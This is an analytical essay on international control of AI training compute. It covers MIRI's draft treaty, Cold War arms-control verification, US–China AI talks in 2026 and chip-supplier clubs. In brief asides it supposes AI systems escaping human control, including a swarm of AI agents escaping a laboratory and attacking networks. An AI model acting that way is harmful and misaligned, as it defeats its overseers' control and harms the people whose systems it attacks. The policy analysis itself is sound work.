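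The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the most serious challenge to their claim. Battleships were then the main measure of naval power. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their total battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, which restricted better designs as well as numbers. Aircraft carriers later replaced battleships, but few admirals expected that in 1922.

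The treaty had no verification system, so it is not a full counterexample, and members cheated. Downs and colleagues report that the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were close to 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, and that the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. Members also shifted some of their competition to cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later. Still, for more than a decade the main naval powers limited the weapon they valued most, largely because each feared the cost of an unlimited race.

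The claim also depends on what counts as a substitute. After a state has given up a weapon, a historian can nearly always find another that served some of the same purposes. Emery-Xu and colleagues would have a stronger argument if they defined "substitute" before looking at the cases. There are few great powers and few important military technologies, so the absence of a precedent is weaker evidence than it sounds. They acknowledge that there is no precedent for "intelligent" technology either.

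A training cap would require less of a great power than giving up AI would. The United States and China would keep their existing models and could still use them in their armed forces, much as the naval powers kept most of their battleships. They would give up only faster improvement. Whether they could accept that depends on how much each further improvement is worth. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that nuclear arms reductions became possible once each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, because additional warheads then added little. If the military value of better AI levels off in the same way, B will fall and a cap will become easier to keep, but if each new generation brings another large advantage, B will stay high.

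A large lead also makes the leader reluctant to accept limits, since a cap lets others catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore expect verifiable limits to be easiest before any country is far ahead, but the United States already has a large lead over China in compute. They consider it more feasible to create a non-proliferation regime, in which the great powers keep the technology and stop it from spreading to others. This would need less intrusive monitoring and could use the Security Council's power over weaker states, but the United States and China could keep racing each other.

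## An agreement run by the United States and China

A rule that limits American and Chinese developers needs the consent of both governments, so some proposals would let the two run the regime themselves. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has long warned that AI could escape human control. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues want to halt AI development well short of superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and to keep it halted for decades if necessary. They accept that governments lacked the political will to sign in 2025. Readers who don't share their fear can still use the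 draft to see what two rivals would have to settle before either could rely on a training cap.

### The council, the director-general and the thresholds

Any state could join the agreement, but the United States and China would govern it as the first two members of an Executive Council. The council would set policy, fund the regime and decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general. The council would appoint the director-general for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them. Scher and colleagues compare the council to the IAEA's board, though that board has 35 members, none of whom has a veto.

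The director-general could change a threshold at once if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it, and either council member could veto it. The draft sets these starting values:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance and uses only approved methods; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree |
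| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The ban would start at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, used about three times that much, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded the limit. Anyone can download some of those models, so the draft limits further training without trying to stop people from using them.

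Scher and colleagues set a low cap because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. They also cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run three years from now would match a run of 2.7 × 10^25 today, and a fixed cap would gradually stop working. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI and into better AI chips. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in the organisations most likely to break the ban.

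This part of the design is the hardest to enforce. The leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff by the draft's estimate, so governments could keep track of many of them. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI. Counting chips would not reveal such work.

### Finding the chips and checking their use

Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s doing low-precision arithmetic at 50% efficiency take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so owners of smaller clusters could do little damage. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above this limit, and would update the register every 90 days. Companies could keep their chips, but would have to get approval and give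 two weeks' notice before moving them. The technical body would track new chips from the factory and supervise the destruction of old ones.

Intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, according to Scher and colleagues. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. The uncertainty matters because a hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach the banned level in about a month. Domestic police could find such a cluster through sales records and electricity bills if their government wanted them to, but the other power would worry that it did not.

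Inspectors would use cameras and power meters inside declared facilities and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also require slow network cables between chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so slow cables would permit a chatbot service while making large-scale training impractical. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

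The draft treats the use of existing models as mostly harmless, because in August 2025 it was not clear that they could speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues warn that once models can do a substantial share of that research, a regime has to control their use as well as their training, which requires more intrusive monitoring. If Amodei is right that AI has begun to speed up its own development, a treaty drafted now would probably have to let inspectors see what models are working on.

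### Each power as its own inspector

Both governments could check the technical body's findings themselves. The body would pass all its declarations, monitoring data and inspection results to both, and each would compare them with its own satellite images, intercepted communications and reports from informants. The draft also obliges members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. Beijing would probably resist a clause that helps its engineers defect, and Washington might too if its own engineers knew military secrets.

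Under MIRI's draft agreement, any member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. If the council agreed by consensus, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The United States could therefore block an inspection of an American data centre by withholding its agreement. Under the chemical weapons convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

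The council's need for consensus also limits how it can handle disputes. A state accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the council can investigate, demand that the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions". But it could not find either founding member in breach without that member's consent.

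Protective actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The draft makes them a last resort, normally after sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The attacking state must publish its aims and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not annex territory. It can act without the council's permission, but the council reviews the attack afterwards. The other members promise not to retaliate.

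The draft's legal basis for strikes is weak. It relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that a training run qualifies. States outside the agreement would not have promised to tolerate strikes. The threat is also much less believable between the two founders, because an American attack on a Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Each would deter the other mainly through its ability to resume unrestrained training, which is the term R in the condition given earlier.

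### Why the draft gives the decisions to two states

Scher and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could achieve much by halting AI development alone. If the United States stopped, they expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next closest country might catch up in a couple of years. The two therefore need to reach an agreement with each other first and then bring in all other countries.

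Under this design, members would put pressure on states that stay out by refusing to sell them AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and could also cut off their access to cloud computing and AI models. If those states tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and take protective actions. States that joined could keep buying and using chips under supervision, which would be the main benefit for most of them.

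The draft gives two reasons for keeping the council small. No AI agreement would work without the United States and China, and decision-making should reflect that. A rule is also easier to change when fewer governments have to approve the change. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on checking each other with their own intelligence services, whatever a neutral agency reports.

The last point is persuasive, given how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved. The first supports giving both powers a veto, but it does not explain why Japan or India should have no vote. A council of two can act quickly when its members agree but cannot act when they disagree, and delay is harmful because efficiency triples each year. The need for consensus at least makes the cap hard to relax under short-term pressure.

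### How Washington and Moscow checked each other

MIRI's draft takes much of its method from the nuclear arms treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed from 1972 onwards. The two countries used four tools to verify the limits on their arsenals themselves, rather than leaving this to a neutral agency.

Treaties use the term "national technical means" for satellites and similar equipment used to monitor from a distance. The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibited each side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding things from them. The agreements limited missile launchers rather than warheads because satellites could count silos but not warheads. Similarly, the 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect.

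Under the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missiles were and shared almost all the signals that the missiles transmitted during test flights. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, required updated figures on their weapons twice a year and a notification whenever certain weapons moved. The two governments exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under New START.

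*On-site inspection.* The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 stationed American inspectors outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors outside a plant in Utah. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the factory. New START allowed up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. At a missile base, inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design.

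American and Soviet delegations met privately in joint commissions to settle complaints and technical questions. The American complaint about the Krasnoyarsk radar went to one of these commissions, which had no neutral members and could not issue orders.

Much of this could work for AI hardware, since inspectors could arrive at short notice to count chips as they once counted missiles. Monitoring what passes through a site's gates would help less, because a truck's size shows whether it could hold a missile of a given length, while the same racks of chips can run a permitted chatbot or train a banned model.

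### How the INF Treaty and New START ended

The INF Treaty led to the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and its inspections ended in 2001. The United States later concluded that Russia had developed a banned cruise missile after the inspections ended, and made the accusation public in 2014. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The treaty's joint commission discussed the dispute in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, also complaining that China, which was not a party, had built many missiles in the range the treaty banned.

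New START lasted longer. It survived Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014, and inspectors made more than 300 visits before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. The visits never resumed. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both sides stopped sharing data, though Russia said it would respect the treaty's limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in place.

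The INF dispute and New START suggest different weaknesses. In the INF dispute, each government could believe its own evidence, and no one could settle the disagreement. New START suffered because its inspections depended on a working relationship between the two governments, even though Russia still saw some value in the limits. A compute agreement could fail either way, and faster, because a cheating state can train a model in a month but needs years to develop a missile.

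### When inspection reveals too much

In their 2020 article *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explain why agreements like these are unusual. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state to reassure the other side that it is complying, but the same information can help that side attack or gain an advantage. If no level of access can provide enough reassurance without creating that danger, the two states keep arming even though both would prefer a verified limit. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this trade-off in the monitoring of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

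Under New START, inspectors could count warheads without studying them because the warheads were covered. Slow cables might do something similar in a data centre, because an inspector can check a cable's capacity without reading the data that passes through it. Rerunning sample work in a sealed laboratory could also give a yes-or-no answer while keeping the model private, if both sides trusted the equipment.

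Other parts of MIRI's draft make exposure worse. It gathers chips into known places partly so that other states can disable them more easily if a member breaks the rules, so the register of data centres would also be, by design, a list of targets. Developers would have to show the technical body their code and training data for every monitored run, and the body could not withhold anything relevant to compliance from Washington or Beijing. Inspectors could not carry data away, and runs below 10^24 FLOP that used only approved methods might contain few valuable secrets, but companies in each country would still be explaining their work to an organisation that reports to the other country's government.

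The draft allows lighter inspection at military and other sensitive sites, with more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Governments might refuse to sign without that concession. But a government planning to cheat would probably do so at a sensitive site, so inspection would be lightest at the sites the other power most wanted to check.

### The positions of the two governments in 2026

The United States has rejected international control of AI in general terms. President Trump called it a "globalist scheme" at the UN on 22 September 2026, according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he also warned, beside President Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, that regulation could hamper innovation.

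China says it is open to oversight within the UN, and since 2023 it has supported talks there on an international institution for AI. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed its own AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the United States and China to work together against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but none of this commits China to admitting American inspectors.

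Despite Trump's position on international control, the two governments talked about AI for most of the year. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Zhu (2026), in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*. Officials planned a first round for mid-September. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described it as their first official talks solely about AI in Trump's second term.

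According to a White House fact sheet on Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments would hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

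On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Commerce Department tightened its controls on chips and rented computing on 16 November, and the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The most specific outcome of that meeting concerns military AI. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

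The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi's remark about human control and an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but no promise about military decisions. It also quotes Trump as calling for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted on 28 November that neither government had explained how the military commitment would work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

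### What they agreed and what they could verify

| Subject | Status | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | Agreed in September | Whether the meetings take place |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Whether messages get through, but not whether the other side reports every incident |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected by Bessent in November | The documents it receives, but not what they leave out |
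| Humans in major military decisions | Agreed in November, according to Bessent | Very little without access to military software |
| Limits on training or on chips | No announced agreement | Nothing yet |

The military commitment would be especially hard to check. An operator can switch a weapon from waiting for human approval to acting alone by changing its software, and satellite images would not show the change. "Involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a thousand at once. The commitment may still influence how each country's officers design and buy weapons, and it gives both sides wording to cite after an accident.

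An incident channel needs less verification, because a government that uses it usually wants the other government to believe the message. If a swarm of AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese networks, Washington would have good reason to tell Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. The channel would be less useful for incidents that a government found embarrassing and thought it could hide.

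In MIRI's plan, the full treaty comes only after several stages. The first involves joint declarations and limited disclosure of hardware, and the second adds secure channels and advance notice of large training runs. The 2026 agreements cover some of these early steps, but the two governments have not announced any exchange of figures on chips or data centres, which later verification would depend on.

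The United States and China may want different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw the earlier AI dialogue under Biden partly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the Americans treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators now coordinate most AI business between the two governments. They meet often, which helps, but the analysis predicts that the talks will lean towards trade matters such as export controls. The negotiators could then treat AI safety as something to exchange for concessions on tariffs or soybeans.

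### Life without a judge

Critics of a two-power agreement can point to the INF dispute, in which the United States and Russia accused each other of violations for years and nobody could rule on the evidence. MIRI's council would have the same defect. Defenders can reply that the Cold War treaties worked for long periods without a judge, because each side decided for itself whether the other was complying and could respond without a vote. A court would not have helped much, since the United States rejected the ruling against it on Nicaragua and China rejected the one against it on the South China Sea.

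That reply works better for the two powers than for everyone else. Other governments have weaker intelligence services and would have to choose between an American and a Chinese version of events. The council could reduce the problem by letting the technical body publish its findings without permission, as the chemical weapons inspectors did on Syria. The draft lets the director-general release detailed test results if this might reduce the risk of human extinction, but each founder can veto the technical body's decisions, and together they can dismiss its head.

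### If relations sour

US–Chinese cooperation often stops when the two countries quarrel about something else. After US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several military talks and suspended cooperation on climate. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. An AI channel might also go unused in a crisis, when it would matter most. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think the new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and politics in Washington threaten the current calm.

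New START gives some grounds for hope, since its inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea. The inspections were part of a detailed treaty that both militaries found useful, whereas the talks China suspended had not yet produced much. If a compute agreement already had inspectors in place and was giving both governments real information, they would lose more by abandoning it than by suspending talks.

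MIRI's draft is also meant to make leaving difficult. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and, before leaving, disable its large chip clusters or transfer them to a site the council approved. This might work on a middle-sized country, but the United States would hardly surrender most of the world's AI chips to a council whose only other member was China. Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices, such as switches that would let each power permanently shut down the other's clusters. Those would deter withdrawal but also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis.

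### Everyone else

Under the draft, a hospital in India that wanted to use more than 10^22 FLOP to train a model would need both an American and a Chinese inspector to agree, unless the technical body had made an exception for medicine. The Indian government could propose changes to the treaty, but the council could ignore them, and could amend the text for all countries by consensus among its own members. Countries would accept this only if they greatly feared superintelligence or needed to keep their access to chips.

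The two powers would be bound by the same limits as everyone else, unlike the nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would also give up the most, since they have the most advanced developers. The council could admit more members later, and the draft gives each state a representative in the division that defines restricted research. But India would still depend on the goodwill of two governments, which might use their inspectors to hold back competitors.

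States that refused to join could also attract the developers the agreement was meant to stop. By the earlier estimates, about 18% of the world's AI compute, or some three million H100-equivalents, is outside the United States and China. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% efficiency would pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in three days. A company could move its researchers to the Gulf or Southeast Asia and train on chips already there.

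Export bans would wear such a country down only gradually. Washington and Beijing could also threaten sanctions, and few governments would want to defy both. But because the supply chain is divided, they would need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan to enforce the bans, and the draft gives none of the four an initial seat on the council.

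## Clubs of chip suppliers and allied states

The United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan could also form a supplier club without China. Advanced AI chips depend on products that only these five can supply, so the club could sell only to countries that meet agreed conditions. It could not legally bind outside states, but trade treaties make exceptions for security, so governments are largely free to decide what their companies export. An outside state that wanted the chips would have to accept the conditions, even if it had no say in them.

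A club of chip suppliers and allied states can work only if its members control something that outsiders need and can't easily get elsewhere. The members must also agree on conditions, check who meets them, and stop supplying those who don't. Governments have tried this with bank payments, machine tools and nuclear equipment, with very different results.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) probably has more influence over non-members than any other club, although it has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, set it up in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its members added terrorist financing in 2001. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards, most of them through regional bodies. The process runs as follows:

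1. Members agree by consensus on 40 recommendations. For example, banks must find out who really owns a company that opens an account.
2. Officials from other countries review each country in turn. They study its laws, visit for about two weeks, and rate both the laws and the results, such as convictions.
3. A country with poor ratings normally gets a year to improve. If it doesn't do enough, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees an action plan with it.
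4. Countries with the worst failings go on a "black list", and the FATF calls on all governments to protect themselves against them. In 2025 the list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.
5. Banks become more cautious about customers in listed countries. They ask for more documents, delay payments or close accounts.

Banks are cautious about grey-listed countries because their own regulators can punish them for a careless transaction, not because the FATF tells them to avoid those countries. HSBC, for instance, paid American authorities $1.9 billion in 2012 after Mexican drug cartels had laundered money through it. Once a country is on the list, no government has to vote for a penalty, so the country's allies have nothing to veto. They can still try to prevent the listing. According to press reports, China and Saudi Arabia at first opposed grey-listing Pakistan in 2018 and then gave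 way.

Researchers disagree about how much a listing reduces flows of money into a country. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In 2016, Collin, Cook and Soramäki found that the number of payments between banks into grey-listed countries fell by up to 10%, but payments out did not change. Some studies of earlier blacklists found no average effect on capital flows. Countries are often listed when they have other problems that also deter investors, so the largest estimate may overstate the list's effect.

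The evidence that listing changes laws is stronger. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries were quicker to make terrorist financing a crime, especially if they depended heavily on international finance. Pakistan had to complete 34 tasks before it came off the list in 2022. While it was listed, its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. India had wanted him convicted for years. But a government can pass a law to satisfy the reviewers and then barely enforce it. The lists have had little effect on North Korea, which already had few links to foreign banks.

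An AI club could copy much of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) process. Chip sellers, cloud companies and lenders might become cautious without being told to if the club published a list of countries with inadequate regulators. Chip sellers would probably be less responsive than banks, because a bank loses little by dropping customers in a small country, whereas a chip seller might lose a billion-dollar order. The FATF process also takes years from review to listing, so an AI version could improve a country's regulation but would be too slow to interrupt a month-long training run.

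### COCOM and the Toshiba sale

Clubs that control goods have had more trouble with leaks. From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) restricted exports of militarily useful technology to the Soviet Union, China and other communist states. Its members were most of the NATO countries, Japan and eventually Australia. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination* (2023) describes it as an informal body without a binding agreement. It was secret until 1953, which helped European governments avoid a dispute with voters and made Soviet retaliation less likely.

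National experts drew up lists of goods, and each government wrote the lists into its own law. Every change to the lists needed unanimous agreement. A member that wanted to sell a highly controlled item to a banned country needed the consent of all the others, so any member could veto such a sale. The United States asked for the most exceptions and cast the most vetoes.

The members' main benefit was information about each other's exports. A French company had less reason to resent losing a Soviet order if its government knew that a German competitor wasn't taking it. But the members disagreed about how much to ban. American exports to Eastern Europe fell from $350 million a year in 1947 to less than $10 million in 1952, and Washington often favoured a total embargo. The Europeans traded more with the East and from the mid-1950s pushed successfully for shorter lists of banned goods.

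COCOM's best-known failure began in 1981, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines for $17.4 million. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. According to King's College London, Japan's trade ministry believed they were a simpler model that COCOM's rules allowed. Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, supplied computer controls. COCOM had no inspectors, and the sale came to light only after an employee of a trading company involved wrote to the committee in 1985. Japan had acknowledged the violation by July 1987, after what the CIA's *The Toshiba Case* calls months of "foot-dragging".

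The US Senate voted 92 to 5 that summer to ban imports from Toshiba. American companies lobbied against the ban because it would cost them millions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987). In 1988 Congress settled for a three-year import ban on Toshiba Machine, while the much larger parent company lost only US government contracts. The harm from the sale was uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* notes that American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers became quieter before or after the machines arrived.

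Other companies besides Toshiba broke the embargo. Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Companies in many countries could make these machines, so the embargo worked only if all of them refused to sell.

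A chip club would have an advantage in controlling the most advanced lithography machines. Only ASML makes them, so a Dutch refusal to export them is enough even if every other supplier cheats. Finished chips are harder to control because they pass through many resellers, any of whom can divert them. This helps explain how hundreds of thousands may have reached China despite American controls.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

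The Nuclear Suppliers Group formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. It now has 48 members, including Russia and China. They agree by consensus on which nuclear materials and equipment to control, and in 1992 they added goods that also have civilian uses. Each government makes its own licensing decisions and tells the others when it refuses a sale, so that they don't make the sale instead. Unlike a COCOM member, it cannot veto another member's sales.

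Since 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines have generally allowed major nuclear exports only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Proposals for a chip club would likewise have an agency carry out inspections and suppliers refuse to sell to countries that don't cooperate.

The worst leak of nuclear technology bypassed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan supplied uranium enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea until 2003, partly through a factory in Malaysia and trading companies in Dubai, neither of which the group covered. Members have also made exceptions for their partners. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, which admits inspectors to only some of its facilities. China joined in 2004 and later built more reactors for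 Pakistan, arguing that an earlier agreement covered them.

The group has survived these disputes largely because Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. A chip club directed against China would lack that shared interest and would look more like COCOM, which broke up once its members no longer felt threatened by the Soviet Union.

### When an outsider gains by joining

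In his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus worked out when a club can attract members. Every country benefits when others cut emissions, so each is tempted to leave the cuts to others. Members of Nordhaus's club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. A country joins if the tariff would cost it more than its own emission cuts would, after subtracting what it gains from those cuts.

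Nordhaus simulated climate clubs among 15 regions of the world. Without a tariff on non-members, no club that made substantial cuts in emissions held together. Clubs with stricter rules also need larger penalties to keep their members. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few percent was enough for very wide membership, but at $100 a tonne even 10% could not keep every region in.

For a chip club, an outsider would join if

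K < s × V + G

where

- K is what the club's rules cost it,
- V is the value of the chips and computing that the club would withhold,
- s is the share of that value it could not replace from other sources, and
- G is anything else that members receive, such as technical help.

Suppose a Gulf state wants to build a large cloud business, and that V is 100 and G is zero. If it can replace only a tenth of what the club withholds, it loses 90 by staying out. It would accept an inspection system that meant a loss of 30, and even a training cap that meant a loss of 70. If smugglers or Chinese suppliers could replace half, it would lose only 50 by staying out, so it would still accept the inspections but refuse the cap.

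Members also need a reason to enforce the penalty. Nordhaus's tariffs provide one, because a small tariff usually benefits a large economy that imposes it, at the expense of foreign sellers. An embargo, however, deprives members' own chip companies of sales. This hardly matters while chips are scarce, because other customers will buy them, but in a glut Nvidia and its competitors would press their governments to relax the rules.

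US export law covers many foreign products made with American technology, so Washington can also reward members by exempting them from licence requirements. When it imposed new requirements over Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, it exempted countries that adopted similar controls. The Congressional Research Service counts 37 countries that committed to do so. Their companies could then deal with their own governments rather than with American officials.

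### Two plans for conditional access to chips

Belfield modelled the Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows nuclear exports only to states under IAEA safeguards. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the proposed International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards. A state that later complied could start buying again. The agreement would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips, leaving ordinary chips uncontrolled.

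The plan has four phases:

- Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one.
- Sellers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks. The last recorded holder answers for a missing chip.
- Makers build in security features, which could include ways to confirm a chip's location or disable it remotely.
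- Members stop supplying states that refuse the agency's safeguards.

Random checks could work well against large diversions. If a reseller has lost 1% of its chips, an auditor who asks to see 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But the auditor needs a reliable list to choose from, so the registry has to come first.

Belfield expects the agreement to hold because AI chips become outdated too quickly to stockpile, and because members would not want to supply a "compute haven" that attracted developers through lax rules. Belfield admits that the agreement could encourage smuggling, antagonise China and seem unfair to importers such as Saudi Arabia. Belfield's 2024 paper called diversion "relatively small and insignificant", but Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025.

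Two months before Belfield, the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar club in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name comes from Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN, which offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology. Under his proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and use controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting them. Sharing benefits would raise G, so the club could attract some countries that would not join just to keep their access to chips.

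The United States came closest to such a system in January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule. The rule would have let 18 close allies buy chips freely and capped sales to most other countries. Those countries could have raised their caps by agreeing to American conditions on security and exports. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, days before companies had to comply. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued for keeping a tiered system, with better terms for India, Israel and Poland, and for using chips to make deals with countries not firmly on either side.

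### Pax Silica and the other existing groups

Pax Silica is the grouping with the most suitable members. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. It had 24 members by June 2026, according to The National (2026). The European Commission signed the declaration for the EU that month (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

Pax Silica has no binding power. In its founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members "encourage", "seek" and "endeavor", but do not promise to refuse sales, admit inspectors or accept penalties. Its purpose also differs from a compute regime's. A related text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, supports a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and sets no safety conditions for receiving chips. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* finds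 that the initiative focuses less on restricting access to advanced AI than Biden's policies did, and more on making deals.

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive technology. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The declaration provides for five working groups but creates no treaty obligations or automatic trade bans, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

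The Netherlands and Taiwan, which a chip club would need most after the United States, are missing from the ten. The Dutch declined to sign the original declaration and took part only after American pressure, according to WITA. Taiwan began as a guest, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*.

Signing did not give Singapore easier access to chips. A day later, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls, and exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to a group of countries that includes Singapore. Washington may have had good reason to worry about diversion there, but other governments could conclude that membership offers little protection from American controls.

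Pax Silica might still produce a cargo-checking system that a compute regime could use. The State Department has proposed spending up to $50 million on the system, which would start in Panama, compare shipping records with customs declarations, and verify shipments cryptographically. It resembles the tracking Belfield wants for chips. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

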